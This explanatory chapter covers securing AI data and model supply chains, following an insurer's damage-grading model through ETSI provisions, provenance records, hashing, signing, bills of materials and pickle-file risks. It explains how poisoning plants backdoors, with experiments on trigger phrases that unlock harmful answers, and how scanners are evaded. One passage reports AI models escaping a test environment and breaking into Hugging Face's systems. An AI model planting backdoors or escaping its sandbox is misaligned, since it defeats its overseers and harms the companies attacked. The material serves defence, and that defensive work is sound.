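Anyone who can change the insurer's archive of graded photographs can change the damage grader without touching its software. The insurer cannot simply lock the archive, because a machine-learning system needs a steady supply of data, much of it from outside. The insurer has to let data in while tracking where it came from and who changed it on the way. ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) addresses this problem. A data supply chain consists of the people and systems that handle data between its first collection and the training run.

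### Where data can be altered

ETSI distinguishes three ways of tampering with training data, which require different levels of access.

- Data injection means adding harmful examples to a training set, or diluting it with noise. The attacker only needs a way to submit data, and every customer who uploads a photograph has one.
- Label modification means changing the answers attached to the examples. An assessor who marks scratched doors as severe damage leaves the photographs themselves alone.
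- Data modification means changing the examples, for instance by painting a small mark onto stored photographs. It requires full access to the training data.

ETSI also mentions research in which an attacker degraded a model just by changing the order in which the training program saw the examples.

Suppose the insurer's archive contains few vans, so its engineers add 20,000 pictures from a public dataset. The table shows who could interfere at each stage.

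| Stage | What happens at the insurer | Who could alter the data | Likeliest tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Customers upload photographs; engineers download pictures of vans | Any customer; whoever controls a website in the public dataset | Injection |
| Curation | A program crops the pictures and removes duplicates | An engineer or an outside contractor | Data modification |
| Labelling | Assessors grade the damage | An assessor | Label modification |
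| Storage | A cloud provider holds the archive | Anyone with a stolen login | Any of the three |
| Training | The training program sets test photographs aside and works through the rest | Anyone who controls the training machine | Reordering, or changes to the test photographs |
| Feedback | Settled claims enter the archive with their final grades | A customer who gets a wrong grade accepted | Injection with a false label |

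ETSI considers curation and labelling the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, because the people doing this work need access to the raw data and often to the labels. Outsourcing adds to the risk, particularly if a contractor handles data for several companies. Cloud storage gives the insurer less visibility and control, but ETSI judges that the largest providers are usually more secure than a system the insurer would build. The test photographs need as much protection as the training photographs, because an attacker who gives both sets the same false grades can make a spoiled model look accurate.

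In 2021 ETSI knew of no published case in which tampering with a data supply chain had caused substantial harm, although it warned that such attacks are hard to detect. It described a real attempt at injection, in which someone submitted many near-identical files to a malware-scanning website, apparently so that it would classify them as ransomware, even though most of the files would not run.

### How a poisoned example changes a model

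Suppose a dishonest assessor wants the damage grader to overstate the damage to any car with a blue sticker on its bumper. He picks photographs of lightly scratched cars with such a sticker and grades the damage "severe".

The model gives each grade k a score sₖ, and the training program turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

For one of these photographs, an accurate model might give light damage a probability of 0.80 and severe damage 0.02. A common loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded grade. If the recorded grade is the correct one, light, the loss is −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22. If it is the false one, severe, the loss is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91, so the training program treats the model's correct answer as a large error.

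To see where the correction goes, take a much simplified score for severe damage:

s = a·d + b·t + c

Here d measures the visible damage, t is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it isn't, and a, b and c are weights. At the start b is 0, because the sticker means nothing. The slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. One training step with step size η therefore raises b and c by 0.98η each, and a by 0.98η·d.

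The model is now slightly more likely to grade any car as severely damaged. The next photographs in the archive mostly show scratched cars without stickers, with correct grades, and training on them lowers a and c again. Without a sticker, t is 0, so the slope with respect to b is also 0 and b doesn't change. Over many steps, the effect of the false grades therefore accumulates in b. The score for light damage started ln(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.7 higher than the score for severe damage, so once b passes 3.7 and the other terms are back where they began, the sticker alone makes the model grade a scratch as severe damage. The model now has a backdoor, though it still grades cars without stickers normally.

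In a real image model the association is spread over many weights, but the example shows why honest data doesn't cancel the poison and why scattered mistakes do less harm than a consistent pattern. If tired assessors mislabel a few photographs that have nothing in common, there is no weight like b where the errors can build up.

### Poisoning data on the open web

Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

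Split-view poisoning exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, and each user downloads the pictures later. If the owner of a listed website lets the domain registration expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. The attacker cannot change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

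Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images, were to an attacker buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, or tens of thousands of pictures. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across the datasets, and older datasets were more exposed. Carlini told a workshop, in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, that he had bought such domains.

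These prices show how little it would cost to get access, not whether a model would misbehave. Earlier experiments had succeeded with 0.01% of a dataset, but the attacker in those experiments could change the captions as well as the images.

Frontrunning poisoning, the other method, targets sites that let anyone edit a page. Moderators on Wikipedia reverse vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit at a random time rarely reaches a training set. But Wikipedia's official snapshots, which many developers download, copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can predict to the minute when an article will be copied and edit it just before then. The snapshot keeps the false text even if a moderator soon corrects the live page.

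Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a hash for each picture, a short code that users can recalculate to check whether the picture has changed. They suggested countering frontrunning by copying pages in random order or by delaying new edits until moderators have reviewed them. Six of the ten datasets adopted the hash checks. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

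### How many poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed to test whether an attacker must poison a set percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed 0.1%, for example, large models would seem safe because the amount of poison required would grow with the dataset and soon become impractical.

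The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

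The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that frontrunning could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and calculate that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

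The sticker example suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If the training program passes through the data once in batches of a fixed size, 250 poisoned photographs push b upwards 250 times, however many clean photographs the data contains. Souly and colleagues similarly suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples.

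The result also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's case. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. If these results carry over to images, the growth of its archive is no reason for the insurer to relax its controls on poisoning.

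Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one of two ways of writing the poison produced a backdoor that survived clean later training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, while the other worked much less well. The poisoned models scored almost the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the larger size). The backdoor rarely fired right after the original training, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear, so an early test could have missed it.

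Poison made up 0.1% of the training data in these experiments, roughly 600 times the share for Souly's largest model. No one has proven that 250 poisoned documents could put a lasting backdoor into a commercial assistant.

Poisoning the later training directly takes less effort. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker altered 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, adding a trigger phrase to each request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none without it. The experiments also covered poisoned feedback, in which the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appears. Outsiders could attempt a similar attack on a company that trains on its users' ratings.

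Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples sometimes created no backdoor on its own but reliably created one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in language models and in an image classifier. In the sticker example, training only on poisoned photographs would raise both b and c, and the model might learn to answer "severe" every time. Adding clean photographs lowers c, so the sticker is the only remaining explanation for the false grades.

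### Existing rules and their gaps

In a 2021 report, ETSI found no laws, policies or standards specifically on the security of AI data supply chains. Most laws on handling data dealt with privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, limits the use of personal data to specific purposes and requires companies to keep it secure, but lets them decide how. ETSI found broadly similar privacy laws in other countries, including the UK and Japan. A company could therefore comply with privacy law and still have no procedure for detecting false information in its training data.

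ETSI also warned that many people could abuse their privacy rights by asking a company to erase their data at the same time. Losing that data could undermine any model trained on it.

ETSI examined federated learning as a way to share data between companies, which would let several insurers train a model to grade damage without pooling their photographs. The method limits how much of the data any one attacker controls, but it also makes the supply chain harder to assess.

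ETSI concluded that ordinary cybersecurity would deal with many of the threats, but that guidance specific to AI data would still be useful. ETSI describes the report's successor, TR 104 048, as having the same scope, including the gap analysis. Security agencies issued more specific guidance in May 2025, and EN 304 223 added more that December.

Six agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, including the US National Security Agency and the FBI, wrote the May guidance. The version from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) lists ten general practices, from tracking where data came from to deleting it securely. It also covers web-scale datasets, malicious changes and data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a system receives. The guidance is not binding, so companies that want a requirement to put in a contract need ETSI's standard.

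### Keeping a provenance record

A provenance record shows where data came from and what people did to it. Provision 5.2.4-2 of EN 304 223 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of retrieval. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that these details let them check whether a reported attack reached their data.

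The requirement covers only public data, such as the insurer's pictures of vans. For the claims archive there is a weaker provision, which recommends documenting the sources of all training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback. The insurer should keep the same record for both, because a bribed assessor is at least as plausible a threat as a hijacked website. An entry could look like this:

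| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Picture 148213, white van |
| Source | Web address, with the name and version of the public dataset |
| Retrieved | 3 March 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Hash | Value from the dataset's list and value at download; they match |
| Grade | Moderate damage, from assessor 17 on 5 March |
| Changes | Engineer 4 cropped the picture on 6 March; the result is picture 148214 |
| Use | Training data for versions 5 and 6 of the damage grader |

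The last field is easy to forget, but without it the insurer could find a bad picture and not know which models were trained on it. Saving the cropped picture as a new item follows advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners to store a permanently changed item as a new entry and document the change.

They also recommend a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't alter existing ones unnoticed. Such a database can conflict with a customer's right to erasure. One solution is to store the photographs separately, so that the insurer can delete a photograph and record when it did so in a new entry. Its lawyers would need to check what the remaining entry may contain.

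The insurer can't keep such a record for the data used to train the downloaded image model or the rented language model. The agencies advise asking the developers of such models to describe their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certificate wouldn't rule out compromised data that the developer hadn't discovered.

### Hashing, signing and restricting access

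A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. Changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different value. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same value.

Suppose the maintainer of the van dataset lists a harmless picture and publishes its hash. The domain hosting the picture later expires, and a stranger buys it and replaces the picture with a poisoned one. When the insurer downloads the new picture, the program calculates its hash and discards the file because the hash doesn't match the published one. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this check for every download.

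Now suppose the stranger had put x₁ on the website in February. The maintainer then lists the poisoned picture with the hash h = H(x₁), and every later check succeeds. The hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since 1 March, not that it was harmless on that day. The check can also reject good data, because a picture's hash changes if the website resizes it.

An intruder in the archive could replace both a photograph and its stored hash. ETSI therefore recommends digital signatures. The insurer signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a change. To avoid signing every hash separately, it can build a hash tree. The insurer hashes the stored hashes in pairs, repeats this with the results until a single root hash remains, and signs that root. Checking one photograph in an archive of a million against the root takes only about 20 further hashes.

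ETSI also calls for protecting the description of the preprocessing, the training settings and random seeds, the initial and final weights, and the test results. An auditor could use these to repeat the training and confirm that the data produced the model, but this takes a lot of computation. Checking only some of the training steps takes less, but ETSI warns that a strong attacker would probably get past such a check.

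Signatures do not protect against an authorised person who signs a false grade, so the insurer has to limit what each person can do. ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to do development and tuning in dedicated environments with minimal access rights, and to keep non-public training data there. The insurer could let the web form add photographs but not replace them, and require a second assessor to approve any change to an old grade. The agencies also advise that whoever revises data should sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the database.

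### Filtering and auditing

EN 304 223 requires that data be checked and sanitised, and that developers and operators repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It doesn't prescribe a method, but ETSI's 2021 report describes several.

Outlier sanitisation removes examples that differ markedly from trusted data. Reject on negative impact (RONI) removes examples that noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. The insurer could apply RONI to a batch of new photographs by training the grader with and without the batch and comparing its accuracy on trusted test photographs. Another method, which requires a good provenance record, is to group the data by source, compare the groups and discard any source that looks anomalous. For images crawled from the web, ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

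Each of these can miss a backdoor. RONI checks for a loss of accuracy, but the backdoored models in the experiments above performed normally without the trigger. ETSI argues for outlier removal on the grounds that poisoned data must lie outside the expected range to have much effect. This is true of documents full of gibberish but less convincing for a genuine photograph of a scratched car with a sticker and a wrong grade. Clarke and colleagues conclude that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset. The agencies themselves call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

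Manual audits run into a problem of scale. If a dataset has N documents, of which K are bad, a random sample of n documents contains at least one bad one with a probability of about

P = 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

If 250 documents in a training set of 100 million are poisoned, an auditor who reads a random sample of 10,000 has about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance. Even these figures assume that the auditor recognises a poisoned document on sight.

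The insurer's own archive is much easier to audit. If it holds 200,000 photographs and 250 have false grades, a sample of 10,000 will contain an average of about 12 falsely graded photographs, and the chance of drawing none is a few in a million. The second assessor should regrade the sample without seeing the original grades, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already read.

The agencies' advice to add clean training data now looks doubtful. The aim is to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues found that adding a lot of clean data made little difference when the poisoned examples were mixed in at random, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made the attack work. More photographs may still improve the damage grader's accuracy, but the insurer shouldn't count them as a defence against backdoors.

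### Responding to a reported attack

Monitoring may give the first warning. The agencies suggest that a slow decline in performance probably means data drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is only a rough guide, because ETSI describes attackers who move a filter's boundary gradually, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

A warning from outside is more useful if the insurer can connect it to its own data. Suppose a researcher reports that every van picture on a website contains a hidden trigger, and that the pictures were already there when the dataset's maintainer listed them. The insurer searches its provenance record for the website and finds 212 pictures, all of which it used to train versions 5 and 6 of the damage grader. It did not use them for version 4, which it trained before downloading them.

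The insurer can put version 4 back into service the same day if it has kept a copy. It then removes the 212 pictures, along with any cropped or resized versions, and trains a replacement from the original downloaded weights. Training version 6 further on clean photographs would be quicker but less reliable. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, and the rate depended on how the poison had entered the data. Claims staff can also use the record to see when versions 5 and 6 were in use and so which payments to review.

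Without a provenance record, the insurer would have had to discard all 20,000 pictures or search them for a trigger it might not recognise. But the insurer could not have detected the problem from the record alone. The day before the researcher's report, the same search of the record would have returned 212 pictures with genuine addresses, accurate retrieval times and matching hashes, so nothing would have looked wrong.

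## Checking the origin and integrity of a downloaded model

After the poisoning report, the insurer retrained its damage grader from the original downloaded weights. That helps only if those weights are the ones their maker published, and if the file that holds them is safe to open. Several things can go wrong between the maker's computer and the insurer's:

- Swapped file: someone breaks into the website, or steals the publisher's password, and replaces the weights with an altered version.
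- False name: an attacker uploads a model under a name that differs from a well-known publisher's by one letter or a hyphen.
- Code in the file: some model files can run commands on the computer that opens them.
- Compromised software package: the model is sound, but a library that the insurer needs to run it contains malicious code.
- Undeclared parent: the publisher fine-tuned somebody else's model without saying so. ETSI's *Traceability of AI Models* (2024) warns that a model can inherit its predecessor's defects, and the insurer can't look up the defects of a parent it doesn't know about.

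### Recent compromises

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack, which began with a malicious dataset. Two weaknesses in how the site processed datasets let the intruder run code on one machine, collect login credentials and move through several internal clusters over a weekend.

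Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models had escaped from a restricted test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to manage their software supply by placing it between their engineers and public collections of software packages.

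Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its own published packages were clean, but customers had to trust the company's findings. The insurer could have checked its model independently if it had recorded a hash before July, or if the publisher had signed the model with a key that Hugging Face never held.

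Stolen credentials also make a publisher's name less reliable. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier incident in which Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting applications. The company revoked some access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. A thief with a publisher's upload token could post a file under the publisher's name.

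Other attackers upload their own malicious repositories. In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) warned of one on Hugging Face called "open-oss-privacy-filter" and linked it to activity on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The warning relied on secondary coverage of research by the security firm HiddenLayer, so its technical details should be treated with caution. Tech Jack Solutions advised anyone who had installed the package to isolate the machine and replace every credential accessible from it. Deleting the model would not be enough, because the code might already have run.

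### Six checks and the ETSI provisions behind them

ETSI EN 304 223 covers these risks in fairly general terms. Provision 5.2.3-1 requires developers and system operators to follow secure software supply chain processes, and 5.1.2-4 requires them to assess the AI-specific risks of any external component. The insurer could turn these provisions into six checks, in the order below.

| Check | What the insurer does | Provision | What a pass cannot show |
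|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publisher | Follows the link from the maker's own website and records the account and version | 5.2.3-1 | That the maker still controls the account |
| 2. Hash | Compares the file with the value the maker published | 5.2.4-1.2 | That the original file was harmless |
| 3. Signature | Verifies all the files against the expected signer | 5.2.3-1 | That the signer's model behaves well |
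| 4. Scan and isolated loading | Looks for hidden code, then opens the file on a separate machine | 5.2.3-1 | That a new kind of attack isn't present |
| 5. Provenance record | Reads where the model and its training data came from | 5.2.3-2 | That the entries are true or complete |
| 6. Evaluation | Repeats the maker's tests and adds its own | 5.2.3-3 | How the model behaves on inputs nobody tried |

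The checks that take the least effort come first, so the insurer can reject a bad file before opening it. No provision of EN 304 223 mentions digital signatures or bills of materials, so a company could conform without either. Hobbyists who upload weights are also unlikely to have read the standard, and ETSI accepts that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to systems involving open-source models.

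### Comparing the hash

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. The insurer calculates the hash of its download and compares it with the developer's, as it did with the pictures of vans.

As in the photograph archive, an intruder who can replace a file can probably also replace a hash stored beside it. The insurer should therefore also look for the hash on the maker's own website, and keep a copy of it. If a later download of the same version gives a different hash, somebody has changed the file, even if the page now shows the new hash.

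This check is still needed when a model is downloaded over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects the model in transit but not against changes after it arrives, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

### How a signature over a model's files works

A model usually consists of several files. Besides the weights, it may include a configuration file, a description of how to prepare the input, and program code. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions, and every signature would still be valid.

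OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses one signature for the whole set. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. Two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the signature format. The signing program first makes a manifest, a list of every file's path p and hash H(F):

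M = [(p₁, H(F₁)), (p₂, H(F₂)), …, (pₙ, H(Fₙ))]

It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key:

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The result goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model. To verify the model, the insurer's program checks σ against M with the publisher's public key, then recalculates the hash of each file and compares it with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a language model from IBM. Verification succeeded at first but failed after the configuration file was deleted, even though the weights were unchanged.

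The publisher can sign the model with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or a "keyless" method from Sigstore, an open-source signing service. In the keyless method, the publisher logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the account to the signature and records the signing in a public log. Publishers can check the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

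The insurer has to tell the verification program whose signature to expect. An attacker can sign a malicious model with his own account, and the signature will be valid. If the insurer copies the expected name from the attacker's page, the malicious model will pass the check.

### Files and copies outside the signature

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this through templates and other supporting files that people often change after signing. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open model hubs. The insurer should therefore check which files the manifest lists.

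A signature also stops applying when someone converts the model. Many people download a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Often a third party makes the copy, and its weights file no longer matches the one the original maker signed. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

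*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do that. It looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for quantized language models, and was able to assess 198. None of the 198 recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, partly because GGUF has no field for this information.

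Liu and Tsai were able to reproduce some of the copies, however, by supplying two settings that the model pages had left out. They tried eight files from four repositories that disclosed the other inputs, and exactly recreated seven on one common type of processor and five on another. Publishing those two settings would therefore have made most of these files checkable.

When the insurer fine-tunes the model, the original signature no longer matches. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models need to be measured and signed again. The insurer should sign each version of the damage grader and have the claims system refuse to load any file that fails verification. The system would then reject weights that an intruder swapped in after the download was checked.

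### Why opening a model file can run code

Python, the main programming language for machine learning, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object. Some create numbers or lists, while others import a named Python function and call it with values from the file.

Legitimate programs use this feature to restore complicated objects. For example, a file may call a function that reads the weights and arranges them in a grid. But the same instruction can call a function that runs operating-system commands. These commands run with the engineer's access rights as soon as the engineer opens the file, before the model has graded any photographs. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

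Safer file formats leave out executable instructions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights, so the loading program doesn't call functions named in the file. This protects the computer but doesn't make the model trustworthy, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights and can be stored in a SafeTensors file.

Kellas and colleagues measured how common pickle still was in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle model. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Many others offered both formats, so an engineer can avoid pickle there by choosing the other file.

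*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), however, found that across the whole site, where most models have few users, only 6.6% of models released with weights used SafeTensors. A specialised model for car damage may well be among those with few users.

### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

A scanner looks for signs of malicious code and warns the user if it finds any. A restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has used such a loader by default since version 2.6.

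Kellas and colleagues compared their tool, PickleBall, with two scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions a harmless model needs, and allows only those.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
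| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch loader | Fixed list of approved functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | List of approved functions for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

The restricted loaders caught every malicious model but also blocked many good ones. The insurer would notice, because image models were among the worst affected. Of 51 models made with YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, the PyTorch loader opened none and PickleBall opened 15. An engineer with a deadline may turn the protection off, and Kellas and colleagues found that some libraries already do this for their users.

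The scanners probably did better in this test than they would against a new attack, because earlier scanning projects had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models. The loaders' perfect scores may not last either. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports new attacks that evaded existing scanners and, in one case, the PyTorch loader.

Because malicious models are rare, most of ModelScan's alerts would be false even if it wrongly flagged only 6.3% of harmless models, as it did in the test. Pradhan and colleagues cite one scan of about 760,000 models that found 91 malicious ones, or roughly one in 8,400. If ModelScan checked a million models with the same share of malicious ones and performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 106 of 119 malicious models and raise more than 63,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 600 would be real. Another scan found 14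 malicious models among 12,793, and with that share about one alert in 66 would be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms may learn to ignore them.

The insurer should therefore choose SafeTensors when it can. If the model it wants exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can scan it and open it on a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords or claims data, so any malicious code in the file would have no sensitive data to steal and no way to send it out. The engineer then saves the weights as a SafeTensors file, moves only that file to the training machine, and wipes the temporary one.

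The libraries need the same care. The insurer can pin each package to an exact version and hash, test updates on the temporary machine, and avoid installing extra packages just because a model's page recommends them.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components, models and datasets in a system. If somebody finds a flaw in a library or a parent model, the insurer can search its bills of materials to see whether any of its systems use it, much as it searched its provenance record for the poisoned van data.

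There are two main formats. CycloneDX, from OWASP, has an entry type for machine-learning models, with fields for their ancestors, training data and intended task. SPDX 3, from the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI and datasets, and can record relationships such as which dataset a model was trained on. A simplified CycloneDX entry for the retrained damage grader could look like this, with shortened hashes:

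```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "damage-grader",
  "version": "7",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4be1...c07a"}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "general-image-model",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a93f...18d2"}]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
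      "task": "image classification",
      "datasets": [
        {"type": "dataset", "name": "claims archive, March 2026"},
        {"type": "dataset", "name": "public van pictures, 212 removed"}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The complete document would also list PyTorch, the other libraries and the claims software. The "ancestors" field matters most for a downloaded model because it should name the parent model.

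ETSI's standard refers readers to work on software bills of materials by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Agencies from the G7 countries have also worked on a common approach to such lists for AI. Until buyers and suppliers settle on one set of fields, the insurer's contracts should name the format and fields it wants.

A bill of materials contains only what its author chose to declare. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's lineage without cryptographically verifying it. The publisher can include the bill of materials in the signed manifest, which shows who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since. But a publisher who hid the parent model could still sign a bill of materials with an empty "ancestors" field. Fingerprints, which identify a model by features it already has, can sometimes reveal that the model was copied from an undeclared parent.

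### Recording a model's history

A bill of materials describes only one version of a system, so the insurer needs a history to find out how version 6 of the damage grader became version 7. ETSI calls the entries in this history "model trace records" and recommends that they cover a model's whole life, including both its development and its operation. For training, the records should include the software environment, the settings and any values the program chose at random.

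ETSI describes a standard way to write this down, the PROV model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as a weights file. An activity is something that changes or produces entities, such as a training run. An agent is a person or organisation with responsibility for them. Fixed relationships connect the elements:

- version 7 *was generated by* training run 31
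- training run 31 *used* the claims archive and the downloaded weights
- version 7 *was derived from* the downloaded weights
- training run 31 *was associated with* engineer 4

If the maker of the downloaded weights later reports a defect, a program can follow the "derived from" links to find every version that may have inherited it.

Records of inputs and outputs are also useful. ETSI suggests looking for pairs of inputs that are almost identical, say 99.99% alike, but get very different results, which may be a sign of evasion. For the insurer, that might be two photographs of the same scratched door, one graded light and the other severe.

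PROV has no rules for storing records or protecting them from tampering. ETSI proposes distributed ledgers, which are databases that several parties hold jointly so that none of them can rewrite the records without the others noticing. These make sense when companies that don't trust each other train a model together. The insurer trains its model alone, and the signed, append-only database it already uses for its photographs would be simpler. ETSI goes too far when it suggests that records in a ledger can be trusted because they are immutable, since a ledger will also preserve mistakes, such as engineer 4 entering the wrong dataset.

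### Why retraining may not give the same weights

An auditor who uses complete records to repeat training run 31 will often get a model whose hash differs from version 7's, even if everybody has been honest.

Some of the differences arise because the training program shuffles the photographs at random and may give new parts of the model random starting weights. The insurer can make these random choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number the program uses to generate them.

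Arithmetic is harder to control because computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time. But it calculates 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because it rounds 1008 up. Graphics processors split large sums among thousands of units, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software version or even from one run to the next. The errors are tiny, but they can grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

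ETSI calls training reproducible if the same set-up produces the same results under a chosen criterion. The easiest criterion to meet is the same overall accuracy, for which ETSI advises comparing at least 30 runs. A stricter one is the same answer for every test photograph, and identical weights are stricter still. Two versions of the damage grader could both get 910 out of 1,000 photographs right and still disagree on as many as 180, if each makes 90 mistakes and they have none in common.

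An auditor therefore can't treat a different hash as proof of tampering, or equal accuracy as proof that nobody tampered. Liu and Tsai measured how well small changes can be hidden among the normal differences between quantized copies, whose files vary slightly with build settings. Random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as an honest difference between builds, and their statistical test didn't detect a carefully targeted change. When they used one compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, any difference became suspicious. The insurer can do something similar by fixing its software versions, using deterministic settings where PyTorch offers them, and retraining on the same type of processor.

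### Repeating the evaluation

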